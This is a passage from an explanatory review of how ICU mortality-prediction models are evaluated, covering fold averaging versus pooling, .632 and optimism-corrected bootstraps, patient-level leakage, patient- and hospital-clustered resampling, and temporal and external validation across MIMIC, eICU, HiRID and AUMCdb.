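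Published studies use several of these definitions. *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients* (2023) reports an AUROC of 0.813 ± 0.007 on the test folds of a five-fold cross-validation on MIMIC-III. If the 0.007 is an SD, the corrected interval is about ±0.013. *A Comprehensive Benchmark for COVID-19 Predictive Modeling Using Electronic Health Records* (2022) mainly uses ten-fold cross-validation because small random test sets give unstable results. It also tests its models on the latest 20% of patients, but the SD it reports for that test is over five seeds, which doesn't measure the instability from a small test set.

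### Averaging scores or pooling predictions

A team can average the AUROCs from each fold, or it can pool the predictions from all folds and calculate a single AUROC. The results can differ because pooling involves comparing risks predicted by different models.

For example, two folds might each contain one patient who died and one who survived. In the first fold, the model predicts a risk of 0.30 for the patient who died and 0.20 for the survivor. In the second, a model that predicts lower risks overall gives them 0.15 and 0.10. Each fold has an AUROC of 1, so the average is 1. Pooling the four predictions places the second patient who died (0.15) below the first survivor (0.20), so only three of the four pairs of a death and a survivor are ranked correctly and the AUROC is 0.75.

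Averaging is usually the better choice, because a hospital would rank its patients with one model rather than mix the outputs of five. However, it compares only patients in the same fold, so five equal folds cover a fifth of the possible pairs. A fold's score is unstable if it has very few deaths and undefined if it has none. Stratified folds, which all have about the same death rate, help.

"Pooling" doesn't always mean the same thing in different papers. Wilimitis and Walsh use it for averaging the folds' curves point by point, which never compares patients from different folds.

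### The refit bootstrap

The refit bootstrap samples patients with replacement and trains a new model on each sample. There are several ways to turn the results into a score.

In the out-of-bag version, the team tests each model on the patients missing from its training set, about 37% of the total. The score tends to be a little too low, because the model has learned from only about 63% of the distinct patients. The .632 bootstrap tries to compensate by mixing in the training score, meaning the score of a model on the same patients it learned from:

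.632 score = 0.368 × training score + 0.632 × out-of-bag score

The .632 formula scores a model too highly when the model memorizes its training data. Suppose the outcomes are random, but a flexible model gets a training AUROC of 1. Its out-of-bag AUROC is 0.5, and the formula gives 0.68 even though the model predicts no better than chance. The .632+ version, which Bradley Efron and Robert Tibshirani published in 1997, gives the out-of-bag score more weight the further it falls below the training score. In this example, the out-of-bag score gets all the weight, so the result is 0.5.

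The statistician Frank Harrell popularized another version, called optimism correction. The team trains a model on each redrawn set, then scores it on both that set and the original data. The average difference between the two scores is the optimism. If the models average 0.89 on their own redrawn sets and 0.87 on the original data, the optimism is 0.02, and a model with a training AUROC of 0.88 gets a corrected score of 0.86. But the original data include the patients in each redrawn set, so the correction is too small for models that memorize their training data. In every version, the team must repeat each step that uses the outcomes, such as choosing predictors, within each redraw.

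For a simple model and a large cohort, the choice of resampling method hardly affects the score. Wilimitis and Walsh fitted a logistic regression with ten predictors to their MIMIC-III visits, 4,320 of which ended in death. The AUROC was 0.818 with the out-of-bag bootstrap, 0.819 with the .632 bootstrap, and between 0.814 and 0.821 with various kinds of cross-validation.

The intervals differed much more, at 0.796 to 0.828 for out-of-bag and 0.813 to 0.825 for .632. The .632 interval is probably narrower partly because the method mixes in the training score, which hardly varies between redraws. The narrower interval isn't evidence that the .632 method estimates performance on new patients more precisely.

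### Refitting in an ICU study

*Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (Pike, 2026) shows how much an interval can widen when it accounts for the choice of training patients. The study trained models on 7,762 MIMIC-III patients and tested them on 43,878 eICU patients from 204 hospitals. All the patients had been in intensive care for at least 48 hours.

Pike compared three sets of inputs. The smallest was mostly each patient's latest measurements. The next added summaries of trends and variability over the 48 hours, and the largest added how often and when staff took the measurements. The main score was log loss, which penalizes a model for giving a low probability to what happened. Lower is better, so a negative difference favours the larger set of inputs.

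Pike calculated the ordinary intervals by keeping the models fixed and resampling whole hospitals, because patients in the same hospital tend to be similar. A further analysis combined 10,000 resamples of the hospitals with 30 refits of the models on resampled training patients.

| Inputs added | Difference in log loss | 95% interval, models fixed | Interval with refits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trends and variability | −0.01446 | −0.01701 to −0.01202 | −0.01905 to −0.01026 |
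| Frequency and timing of measurements | +0.00106 | −0.00087 to +0.00355 | −0.00292 to +0.00807 |

Refitting made the first interval 1.8 times as wide and the second 2.5 times as wide. The models with trends performed better in all 30 refits. Adding the frequency and timing of measurements improved performance in 11 refits and worsened it in 19, so a team with a slightly different set of training patients could have reached the opposite conclusion.

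Pike averaged its main results over 20 training runs, so seeds alone are unlikely to explain the extra width. Most of it probably comes from which patients the models were trained on. The width may be somewhat exaggerated, since a redraw of 7,762 patients contains only about 4,900 different people, and 30 refits give only a rough estimate of the ends of a 95% interval.

Refitting the models could also change a conclusion that looks settled. When Pike gave every hospital equal weight and kept the models fixed, the interval for the effect of adding frequency and timing was +0.00039 to +0.00644, which suggests that these inputs make the predictions worse. If refitting widened this interval by the same factor of 2.5, it would include zero.

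### One public split or many?

The argument for a fixed public split, such as the one in the MIMIC-III benchmark, is that every model is scored on the same patients. A new model can't beat an old one just because its test set was easier, and a team can compare results without rerunning other teams' models. A fixed split also prevents teams from trying several splits and reporting the best. If scores vary between splits with an SD of 0.010, a team that published the best of ten would gain about 0.015 in AUROC on average, which is two-thirds of the gap between logistic regression and the best network in the benchmark.

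Bouthillier and colleagues accept the point about equal treatment but object that comparisons should measure how methods perform on the population, from which any test set is just a sample. Every study that uses a fixed split shares its sampling error. The split may also favour one method, and readers cannot detect this from later papers that use the same split, however many there are.

One split can also miss occasional failures in training. Eve and colleagues trained two language models, BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, to predict the star ratings of reviews. XLM-RoBERTa usually did better but sometimes failed badly, which left BERT with a slightly higher average. BERT came out ahead in only 24% of runs using a single split, compared with 56% when results were averaged over 20 splits. Someone who can train several models and keep the best might still reasonably choose XLM-RoBERTa, but would need to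 know about the failures.

Testing on repeated splits is uncommon in clinical machine learning. Eve and colleagues cite an analysis of 10,963 studies of machine learning in healthcare, fewer than 14% of which reportedly used cross-validation. Computing time is a reasonable excuse for a large neural network, since 20 splits mean training it 20 times, but a poor one for logistic regression or gradient boosting, which usually train in minutes on an ICU cohort.

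A benchmark could get most of both advantages by publishing a fixed list of 20 splits for everyone to use. But nearly every patient would then be in at least one test set and many training sets, so a team that wanted a final check on untouched patients would have to set some aside before drawing up the list.

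## Does it matter whether data are split by patient, admission or ICU stay?

A team can divide data into training and test sets by patient, admission, ICU stay or even hour. For example, a patient might have three ICU stays, two during a March admission for pneumonia and one during an October admission for heart failure. A split by stay can put one March stay in the training set and the other in the test set. A split by admission keeps the March stays together but can separate them from the October stay. Only a split by patient always keeps all three stays in the same set.

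If a patient has data in both the training and test sets, the model may do well on the test set partly because it was trained on that patient's data. This is a form of leakage, which means that the model has information during evaluation that it would not have in use.

### Recognizing the person instead of the disease

Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, explain the problem with four invented people and a model that predicts Parkinson's disease from walking speed alone. The two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and the two with Parkinson's at 0.6 and 0.2. Each person has ten recordings. If a team splits the recordings at random, the model learns that anyone walking at 0.4 is healthy and anyone walking at 0.6 is ill, and it classifies every test recording correctly. If the team tests on people whose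 recordings were not used for training, the model misclassifies the slow healthy person and the fast patient, so its accuracy is about 50%. Saeb and colleagues call the first method record-wise and the second subject-wise.

They then compared the two methods on 10,299 smartphone recordings, each 2.56 seconds long, from 30 people doing six activities such as walking and climbing stairs. With a record-wise split, a random forest had an error rate of about 2%, however many people were in the data. With a subject-wise split, the error was 27% with two people and fell to 9% with 30, or about 7% when the model trained on 29 people at a time. The record-wise error was lower because the model had trained on recordings of the same people doing the same activities. Recognizing a person did not reveal the activity, since everyone did all six.

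Real data don't reveal the true error, so the team also ran a simulation. Each measurement was a sum of four parts:

measurement = 0.5 × disease + b × person + c × recording + 0.1 × shared noise

Disease is +1 for patients and −1 for healthy people. The person term is a random number that stays the same in all of one person's recordings, while the recording term changes with each recording. The team varied b and c from 0 to 2, trained random forests on half the data, and measured the true error on ten new people. The subject-wise error was close to the true error, but the record-wise error was far too low. With only four people, increasing the differences between them (a larger b) hardly affected the record-wise error but greatly increased the subject-wise error. The gap between the methods shrank as the number of people rose to 32, because individuals are harder to tell apart in a larger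 group.

Saeb and colleagues also reviewed 62 papers that used phones or wearable sensors to predict clinical outcomes, 28 of which (45%) had split their data by record. Among the 47 papers with a usable accuracy figure, the median error was 5.6% for those that split by record and 13.0% for those that split by subject. The papers covered different diseases and devices, so the split may not explain the whole difference.

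### Does a subject-wise split solve the problem?

*Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017) contains separate views from two reviewers of Saeb et al, Max Little and Gaël Varoquaux, and a reply from the original team.

Little accepts that a model can confuse identity with disease, but doesn't think a subject-wise split fixes this. If each person's measurements cluster around personal values, holding out a person removes a whole cluster from the training data. The model may then fail because the test data follow a different distribution from the data it was trained on, which Little suggests could explain the high subject-wise errors. Little thinks it is better to find the confounding factor and deal with it directly. A subject-wise split can also give false reassurance. If all the healthy people in a dataset are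 younger than the patients, a model can pass a subject-wise test just by detecting age.

Saeb and colleagues reply that a diagnostic model has to work on new people, so it should be tested on new people. They point out that with a record-wise split, a small study could "diagnose" Parkinson's disease from the length of people's noses. They concede that even subject-wise results can be too optimistic, because developers see the test data while adjusting their models. Varoquaux agrees with Little that changing the split can measure a confounder but not remove it, and argues that the split should depend on the model's intended use. A team should hold out whole patients if the model is for new patients, and later measurements if it is for following patients already in the training data.

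Much of the disagreement is about which error to estimate. A record-wise split estimates the error on further recordings from the same people, while a subject-wise split estimates the error on new people. The subject-wise estimate is more relevant in the ICU because most patients are new to the model. Little's worry about mismatched data also matters less in a large database, because the 5,070 test patients in the MIMIC-III benchmark resemble the other 28,728 much more closely than one person resembles 29 others.

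### How much overlap is there in ICU data?

The benchmark's root cohort has an average of 1.25 stays per patient. If Harutyunyan and colleagues had put a random 15% of stays in the test set, instead of 15% of patients, at most about a third of the test stays would have come from patients who were also in the training data. Splitting by admission would have given the same result as splitting by stay, because the cohort has only one stay per admission.

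The overlap would be much worse in the benchmark's hourly task of predicting death within the next 24 hours, which has 3.4 million samples, or around 80 per stay. If a team assigned hours at random, with 15% going to the test set, about 98% of test hours would have at least one neighbouring hour in the training set. The sample for hour 51 contains everything in the sample for hour 50 plus one more hour of data, and the two nearly always have the same label. A patient who dies contributes up to 24 positive hours in a row, about 20 of which would be in the training set. A model could then get most test labels right by copying the label of the nearest training sample.

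### A patient can die only once

With one prediction per stay, it is less obvious that recognizing a patient helps. A patient can die only in their last admission, so at most one of two admissions of the same patient can end in death. The table shows what happens when the task is to predict death in the hospital and a model predicts the same outcome for a patient's test stay as for their training stay.

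| Training stay | Test stay | Remembered outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Same admission | Same admission | Always right |
| Earlier or later admission, survived | Survived | Right |
| Earlier admission, survived | Died | Wrong |
| Later admission, died | Survived | Wrong |

Suppose 100 patients have two admissions each, with one ICU stay per admission, and 20 of them die in the second. A team randomly puts one admission of each patient in the training set and the other in the test set. On average, ten test admissions end in death and 90 in survival. All ten patients who die in the test set have a training admission marked "survived", as do 80 of the 90 who survive. The other ten have a training admission marked "died", because their second admission is in the training set. A model that predicts the outcome of each patient's training admission gives the deaths the same score as 80 of the survivors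 and a lower score than the other ten. Its AUROC is therefore 0.44, below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

If the two stays belonged to the same admission, the same model would have an AUROC of 1, because both stays would have the same hospital outcome. Splitting by stay is therefore riskier than splitting by admission when the cohort includes several stays per admission. If the outcome is death in the ICU instead, at most one of a patient's stays can end in death, so a model that remembers the outcome of one stay can make a wrong prediction for another, even within the same admission.

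This effect is inferred from the labels, not measured. A real model also uses the patient's current measurements, so any gain or loss from memorizing patients would be smaller than in the example. The argument applies only to predicting death. Another of the benchmark's tasks is to identify 25 conditions, eight of them chronic, such as diabetes. A patient with diabetes in March still has it in October, so a model that had memorized the patient could copy the diagnosis.

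### What ICU studies have measured

Few studies directly compare ways of splitting the data for ICU mortality prediction. The closest is a check in *Predicting Intensive Care Unit Length of Stay and Mortality* (Alghatani, Ammar and colleagues, 2021), which used 44,626 stays of 33,466 patients from MIMIC-III. The team predicted hospital death from vital signs, blood glucose, age, sex, height and weight, and put a random quarter of the stays in the test set. Although 80% of the patients had only one stay, 34.8% of the test stays came from patients who were also in the training set. The team removed those stays and compared the results.

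| | All test stays | Without repeated patients |
|---|---|---|
| Stays | 11,157 | 7,271 |
| Death rate (worked out from the published results) | 12.2% | 12.8% |
| Accuracy if a model predicts survival for everyone | 87.8% | 87.2% |
| Random forest, accuracy | 88.6% | 88.1% |
| Random forest, share of deaths found | 8.9% | 9.5% |
| Gradient boosting, accuracy | 88.2% | 88.0% |
| Gradient boosting, share of deaths found | 16.4% | 16.7% |

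The check gives no sign that recognizing patients helped the models. Accuracy fell slightly for all six models in the study, but the remaining patients had a higher death rate, which alone would lower the accuracy of a model that predicts survival for everyone by 0.7 percentage points. All six models lost less than that, and five of them found a slightly larger share of the deaths.

It is still weak evidence. Alghatani and colleagues don't give an AUROC or AUPRC for the smaller test set, and their models missed most deaths at the cut-off they used. A day's average heart rate and blood pressure also don't identify a patient very well, and diagnoses or clinical notes would do so better. Patients with several stays may also be harder or easier to predict than the rest. A cleaner experiment would keep the test stays the same and compare two training sets of equal size, one with other stays of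 the test patients and one without.

In *DeepSOFA*, Shickel, Loftus and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to predict hospital death every hour, using 48,948 stays from MIMIC-III and 36,216 from a hospital in Florida. They split the data by ICU stay for cross-validation. They then retrained and retested their models, once on each patient's first stay only and once without any patients who had several stays. Performance improved for all models, whereas it should have fallen if leakage had raised the original scores.

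However, the changes also altered the cohort, and an easier cohort could hide any drop in performance from removing a leak. The tests between hospitals help separate the two effects, because performance also rose when the team trained on patients from one hospital and tested on patients from the other. The same patients were very unlikely to appear in both sets, so at least that part of the improvement must have come from the change in cohort.

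Some recent work still splits by record. *NECA* (2026) predicts deterioration in intensive care. For each new record, it finds the 100 most similar records in the training set and uses their outcomes as an input. In MIMIC-IV, one of those records can be another admission of the same patient. All 100 count equally, so one record has little influence on that input, but the rest of the model can also learn from repeated patients. The paper acknowledges that its results may be optimistic and calls for a split by patient.

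### Keep only first stays, or group by patient?

Keeping only each patient's first stay is a simple way to prevent patient overlap between splits. *MultiCardioNet*, which predicts cardiovascular deterioration, does this and is left with 54,551 ICU stays. Any random split of these stays is also a split by patient, and the test set has at most one stay per person.

Keeping only each patient's first stay changes the cohort. In the benchmark's root cohort, it would remove 8,478 stays, or one in five, all of them from returning patients. The resulting score would not measure how well the model works when a patient returns, and results from Shickel and colleagues suggest it could be higher than the score for all stays. A patient's first stay in the database may also not be their first ICU stay. Someone whose earliest stay in MIMIC-III dates from 2001 may have been in the same ICU in 1999.

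Removing every patient with several stays is harder to justify, because a hospital couldn't apply the same rule when using the model. It can check whether a patient has been there before, but it can't know on the first day whether that patient will return.

Grouping by patient prevents the overlap without discarding any stays. *A Machine-Learned Comorbidity Index* (2026) does this by passing each patient number through a fixed function that assigns it to the training, validation or test set. All of a patient's admissions go into the same set, and the assignment stays the same if another team reruns the code. Assigning patients at random works just as well if the team publishes the list. The validation set also needs to be split by patient, or repeated patients could influence the choice of settings.

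The choice hardly matters if few patients return. *Development and validation of a novel metabolic-inflammatory health-related nomogram* studied hospital deaths among older patients with diabetes and cardiovascular disease. It split the data by admission, but over 95% of the patients had only one. The team also checked a patient-level split, keeping only each patient's first admission. The two kinds of split are the same when each patient has one admission, so the check couldn't isolate the effect of splitting by patient.

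There is one argument for letting a patient appear in both the training and test sets. A hospital that retrains its model every year will have some returning patients in its training data, and it can legitimately use their earlier admissions. A study can imitate this by training on earlier admissions and testing on later ones. A random split by admission doesn't do that, because it also trains on later admissions and tests on earlier ones.

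### The patient-clustered bootstrap

Grouping by patient prevents leakage, but the test set can still contain several cases from the same person. The patient-clustered bootstrap allows for this by redrawing whole patients instead of single cases:

1. Save the patient number with each predicted risk and outcome.
2. List the P different patients in the test set.
3. Draw P patients from this list at random, with replacement.
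4. Collect all the cases of every drawn patient. If the woman with three stays comes up twice, each of her stays goes in twice.
5. Calculate the score on the collected cases.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 many times, and take the percentiles as in the ordinary bootstrap.

The number of cases varies between redraws because some patients have more than others. *ObGynLongBench* (Xiang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) uses this procedure with 10,000 redraws to test language models on 1,500 questions about the records of 976 pregnant patients. Its results show that the procedure can be necessary because a model's answers about the same patient can be related. For 240 patients with two questions each, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered the second correctly 61% of the time if it had answered the first correctly, but only 49% of the time if it had not. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were almost equal (67.3% and 66.7%),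 so the strength of this relationship depends on the model.

How much too narrow an ordinary interval is depends on how many cases each patient has and how strongly the model's errors on them go together. A standard formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea. If every patient has m cases and the errors on any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the correct interval is wider than the ordinary one by a factor of:

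√(1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

The table applies this to three test sets, including one from *Representation Before Training* (Lee, Solo and colleagues, 2026), a study of hospital admissions in MIMIC-IV. The two correlations are only examples.

| Test set | Cases per patient | Factor if ρ = 0.1 | Factor if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark, one prediction per stay | 1.25 | 1.01 | 1.06 |
| Lee and colleagues, hospital admissions | 2.3 | 1.06 | 1.28 |
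| Benchmark, one prediction per hour | about 103 | 3.3 | 7.2 |

The formula is exact only for simple averages and equal numbers of cases per patient, and it understates the problem when a few patients have very long stays. For the AUROC of a mortality model, it also helps to count deaths. In the benchmark's task with one prediction per stay, every death belongs to a different patient, so the ordinary bootstrap should be nearly right. In the hourly task, nearly 11,000 of the 523,208 test hours (about 2%) are positive. Each death can account for up to 24 of these hours, so they may come from only about 450 deaths. If all the hours before a death gave the same information, the ordinary interval would be almost five times too narrow.

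Harutyunyan and colleagues seem to have resampled individual hours. Their linear regression for predicting how much longer a patient will stay has an average error of 116.4 hours, with an interval of only 115.8 to 117.0. Resampling whole patients would almost certainly have given a much wider interval. *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework* reports that its own intervals for discharge predictions are also too narrow, because each patient contributes several correlated time windows. It compares training methods with a test that groups the windows by stay.

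Redrawing whole patients doesn't always change the conclusion. In Lee and colleagues' test set, 75% of admissions came from patients with more than one admission. They compared ways of preparing records for a neural network and found 69 significant differences across six pairs of training runs. In a patient-clustered bootstrap with 1,000 redraws, the intervals for all 69 differences still excluded zero. They don't report ordinary bootstrap intervals, so it isn't clear how much wider the clustered ones were.

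## What happens when the test patients come from later years or other hospitals?

A random split by patient puts all of a person's records in either the training set or the test set, but both sets still come from the same hospital and the same years. The score then estimates how well the model would rank other patients from that hospital and period. A hospital that wants to use the model needs to know how well it will do on next year's patients, and the score reflects that only if future patients, treatments and records resemble past ones. To check this, a team can train on earlier years and test on later ones, or train on some hospitals and test on others. Testing a finished model on data from another hospital or source is called external validation.

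Splitting by date can conflict with splitting by patient, because some patients return years later. In *Multi-Task Prediction of Clinical Outcomes in the Intensive Care Unit*, Shickel, Tighe and colleagues (2021) aimed to train on the earliest 80% of 73,190 ICU stays in Florida and test on the rest. They assigned each patient by the date of their first stay, so later stays of early patients also went into the training data. This is probably why the training data contain 83% of the stays, and it means some of them may date from the test period.

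### Training on past years

The public version of MIMIC-III hides the year of each stay, so most studies of it can't split by date. For *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (2019), Nestor, McDermott and colleagues got special access to the real years. They used the first 24 hours of data from 21,877 first ICU stays of at least 36 hours to predict death in the ICU (7.4% of patients) and, separately, a stay of more than three days (47.1%). For each year from 2003 onward, they trained models on all earlier years and tested them on that year. For comparison, they also split the stays at random, as other teams do.

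In 2008 the hospital replaced its record system, and the measurements got new codes. Heart rate, for example, changed from item 211 to item 220045. A model that takes raw codes as inputs treats these as two unrelated variables, and after the change the one it had learned to use was empty. Nestor and colleagues therefore compared the raw codes with a version in which experts had grouped all 181 codes into 68 clinical measurements. The table gives the AUROC for death in the ICU. "Largest fall" is the difference between 2003 and the worst later year.

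| Model | Raw codes: random split | Raw codes: later years | Largest fall | Grouped: random split | Grouped: later years | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.29 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| LSTM | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D (a network built for missing data) | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.07 |

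With raw codes, the random forest scored highest on random splits but also had the largest fall. Grouping the codes cut that fall from 0.29 to 0.06 and, for long stays, cut the random forest's largest fall from 0.10 to 0.03. The team also tried two automatic ways of condensing the codes, one statistical and one based on a medical dictionary, but neither preserved performance as well as the experts' groups.

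The 0.29 drop comes from one software change at one hospital, and a team that groups its codes first would avoid most of it. The grouped columns better reflect ordinary change over the years. In those columns, the random forest dropped by only about 0.02, but the LSTM dropped by 0.07. Some of the LSTM's drop may come from smaller training sets, since the models for the first test years had very little earlier data to train on.

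Nestor and colleagues conclude that evaluations that ignore time will consistently overestimate how well a model predicts. Later results are more mixed. In *Augmenting Mortality Prediction in Critically Ill Adults With Medication Data*, every model did worse on 4,878 patients from a separate period than on the original test set, and the most stable, a random forest, had an AUROC of 0.78. But Uddin and colleagues' main network scored higher in two later periods (0.900 and 0.896) than on its internal test (0.878).

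### Hospitals the model has never seen

The eICU database covers many American hospitals, so a team can hold out whole hospitals for testing. Johnson, Pollard and Naumann (2018), in *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients*, used 50,106 stays from 46 of these hospitals, each with at least 500 stays. They trained a logistic regression on half of the 46 hospitals to predict death in the hospital from the first day's data, then tested it separately on each remaining hospital.

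Cross-validation within the training hospitals gave an AUROC of 0.854, while the AUROC in the held-out hospitals ranged from 0.688 to 0.933. The team found that cross-validation overestimated performance in new hospitals, but not by enough to make it impractical. The cross-validated score was therefore a fairly good estimate of average performance in new hospitals, but a poor guide to performance at any one of them.

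Some of the range is due to chance. If a hospital has 500 stays and 45 deaths, Newcombe's formula gives a 95% interval of about ±0.06 around an AUROC of 0.85. That could explain much of the gap between the cross-validated score and the best hospital's score, but not the 0.166 gap between the cross-validated score and the worst hospital's.

Calibration varied too. The standardized mortality ratio was 0.998 in cross-validation but ranged from 0.56 to 1.43 across the held-out hospitals. This range may reflect errors in the model as well as differences in care.

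### Four databases, at home and away

Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues, in *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*, trained neural networks on one of four databases (MIMIC-IV, eICU, HiRID from Bern and AUMCdb from Amsterdam) and tested them on the other three. The networks predicted death in the ICU from the first 24 hours of stays that lasted at least 30 hours. Patients died in 15.8% of the included stays in AUMCdb and 5.5% of those in eICU. Most admissions were surgical in AUMCdb and medical in eICU.

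| Trained on | Tested on AUMCdb | Tested on HiRID | Tested on eICU | Tested on MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUMCdb | 0.839 | 0.746 | 0.776 | 0.787 |
| HiRID | 0.753 | 0.859 | 0.730 | 0.756 |
| eICU | 0.825 | 0.800 | 0.856 | 0.848 |
| MIMIC-IV | 0.816 | 0.808 | 0.821 | 0.869 |
| The other three databases | 0.827 | 0.785 | 0.828 | 0.839 |
| All four databases | 0.842 | 0.864 | 0.850 | 0.869 |

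On average, a model trained on one database lost 0.067 in AUROC when tested on another. The HiRID model lost the most, 0.129 on eICU, while the eICU model lost only 0.008 on MIMIC-IV. Models trained on the two American databases transferred best, but those databases are also by far the largest, so the advantage could come from more varied patients or just from more patients. Models trained on three databases did about as well on the fourth as the best model trained on a single database. The team also tried five training methods designed to help models generalize, and none was consistently better than ordinary training.

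The home score for HiRID may be slightly flattering, because that database has no patient numbers and nobody can split it by patient.

### When the patients change and the model doesn't

The model trained on MIMIC-IV scores 0.869 on MIMIC-IV patients and 0.816 on Amsterdam patients, a loss of 0.053. A model trained in Amsterdam reaches only 0.839 there, and adding the other three databases to its training data raises that to 0.842. So around 0.03 of the loss probably comes from patients or records that are harder for any model to rank, and the remaining 0.02 or so from using a model trained elsewhere.

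This can happen even with a perfect model. Suppose a model sorts patients into three risk groups, and its predicted risks are exactly right in hospitals A and B. The hospitals have the same medium-risk and high-risk patients, but hospital B sends most of its low-risk patients to an ordinary ward.

| Risk of death | Hospital A: patients (deaths) | Hospital B: patients (deaths) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 600 (12) | 50 (1) |
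| 10% | 250 (25) | 250 (25) |
| 50% | 150 (75) | 150 (75) |
| AUROC | 0.85 | 0.78 |

Hospital A has hundreds of survivors whom the model easily ranks below the patients who died. Hospital B has few such survivors, so the AUROC is 0.07 lower there, although the individual predictions are just as good. A team that developed the model in hospital B and tested it in hospital A would see the AUROC rise by the same amount, and might wrongly conclude that the model generalizes unusually well.

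*Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* describes three checks for this:

- Compare how widely the model's risk scores (on the log-odds scale) spread in the two groups of patients. In the example, the standard deviation is 1.41 in hospital A and 1.28 in hospital B.
- Calculate the AUROC that the new patients would give if every predicted risk were correct. In hospital B this is 0.78, the same as the observed value, so the model isn't at fault.
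- Refit the model on the new patients and see how much better it does.

Rockenschaub and colleagues recommend something close to the third check, which is to train a separate model on the external data and report its score too. In their sepsis results, a model trained on eICU scored 0.749 on eICU and 0.769 on MIMIC-IV, but a model trained on MIMIC-IV scored 0.824 there. Without that comparison, the eICU model's higher score on MIMIC-IV would look like a success.

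This only works with plenty of local patients. In the largest test hospital of Johnson and colleagues, a local model had an AUROC of 0.614 when trained on 200 patients and 0.796 when trained on 2,400, while the model trained on the other hospitals scored 0.849. A hospital with only that many patients to train on could easily conclude that its patients are hard to predict when its own model is weak.

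*Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) proposes using a generative model to measure how similar each new patient is to the development patients, so that a team can evaluate the prediction model separately on similar and dissimilar patients. Its example is predicting death within 30 days of a heart valve procedure, but the approach seems worth trying on ICU data.

### External validations since 2025

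Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues (2025), in *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, found 572 studies that used machine learning to predict the deterioration of ICU patients. Only 84 of them (14.7%) had tested a model at another hospital, where the AUROC was lower by 0.037 on average (95% interval 0.027 to 0.052). The changes ranged from a fall of 0.391 to a rise of 0.140. About half of the results fell by more than 0.05, and 5.5% rose by more than 0.05, which the team attributes to differences between the patients.

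The average may slightly exaggerate the effect of changing hospitals. When a study compared several algorithms, the reviewers recorded the one with the best internal score. That score is usually partly due to luck, so it would tend to fall on new patients from the same hospital too. On the other hand, teams that do external validation may build more robust models than those that don't, so the average could understate the effect for other models.

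Newer studies report very different drops in performance. Rojas, Lyons and colleagues (2025), in *A common longitudinal intensive care unit data format (CLIF)*, tested one model of in-hospital death on 111,440 admissions across nine American health systems. The AUROC ranged from 0.73 to 0.81, and performance was worse than at the model's original hospital. *TWICE* (2026) forecasts how an ICU patient's record will continue. Jang, Yoon and Lee (2025), in *PULSE-ICU*, adapted one large pretrained network to 18 tasks. Both studies report averages over many predictions, of which death is only one.

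| Study | AUROC at home | AUROC elsewhere, without retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Uddin and colleagues, death in hospital | 0.878–0.900 | 0.809 (eICU) |
| Pike, death in hospital, inputs with trends | 0.870 (later years) | 0.819 (eICU) |
| *TWICE*, average of 17 tasks | 0.830 | 0.737 (MIMIC-IV), 0.763 (eICU) |
| Jang and colleagues, average over tasks | 0.865 | about 0.65 (three databases) |

In *TWICE*, the strongest conventional rival to the paper's model scored 0.829 in the original database, 0.741 in MIMIC-IV and 0.734 in eICU. Both models lost a similar amount in MIMIC-IV, so the paper suggests that most of the fall comes from differences between the databases. However, models that tie in the original database can still differ elsewhere. These two did in eICU, where the *TWICE* model scored 0.029 higher than its rival (95% interval 0.011 to 0.048).

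Some studies also use the term "external validation" for tests that are easier than it suggests. Jang and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.864 in eICU and 0.927 in HiRID for death in the ICU, but only after further training on patients from those databases, so these are closer to internal test scores. *Deep learning-based in-hospital mortality prediction using long-term sequential data in ICU patients* trains on MIMIC-IV and counts MIMIC-III as an external test, although both come from the same hospital.

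Scores sometimes hardly change when the test patients come from other hospitals. *Machine Learning–Augmented Traditional Analysis of Lactate vs Lactate-to-Albumin Ratio* reports AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.74 for models predicting death from sepsis, both in eICU, where they were trained, and in MIMIC-IV. It presents this as confirmation that the models generalize robustly. That may be right, but we can't tell without comparing them with a model trained on MIMIC-IV patients, which might have scored 0.80.

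### Redrawing whole hospitals

When a test set covers several hospitals, the ordinary bootstrap resamples patients from all of them together. Each resample then contains nearly the same share of patients from each hospital, so the interval reflects little of how the score would change if the patients came from other hospitals. For Pike's eICU patients, 5,393 of whom died, Newcombe's formula gives an interval of only about ±0.006 around an AUROC of 0.82.

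The remedy, which Pike used, is to resample whole hospitals, as the patient-clustered bootstrap resamples whole patients. A team must also decide whether to weight patients or hospitals equally, because large hospitals dominate a score that weights patients equally.

Even this interval describes an average over many hospitals, and it narrows as more hospitals are added to the test set. The manager of a hospital outside the test set needs to know how much AUROC varies between hospitals. *COMBIO* (2026), a study of a risk score based on routine blood tests, gives enough detail to estimate this roughly. The study calculated a separate AUROC for death in each of 112 eICU hospitals. The middle half of the hospitals had AUROCs between 0.674 and 0.725, and the combined estimate was 0.704 (95% interval 0.696 to 0.711).

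The team also reports that 55% of the variation between hospitals was due to real differences rather than chance (the I² statistic). If the scores follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 0.038, and real differences alone would give a standard deviation of about 0.028. The AUROC in a new hospital would then usually lie between 0.65 and 0.76, a range about seven times as wide as the published interval for the average.

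A team that tests only on MIMIC-IV can't make this calculation, because it has only one hospital to resample. More patients from that Boston hospital would narrow the team's interval without adding information about how hospitals differ.

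## How much can tuning on validation data inflate a score?

Before a team tests a model, on its own patients or another hospital's, it has usually trained many versions with different settings and kept the one that scored best. That best score is partly due to luck, so it tends to be too high. Whether luck also inflates the published score depends on which patients the team used to choose the version and which it used to calculate the published score.

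| What the team does | Effect on the reported score |
|---|---|
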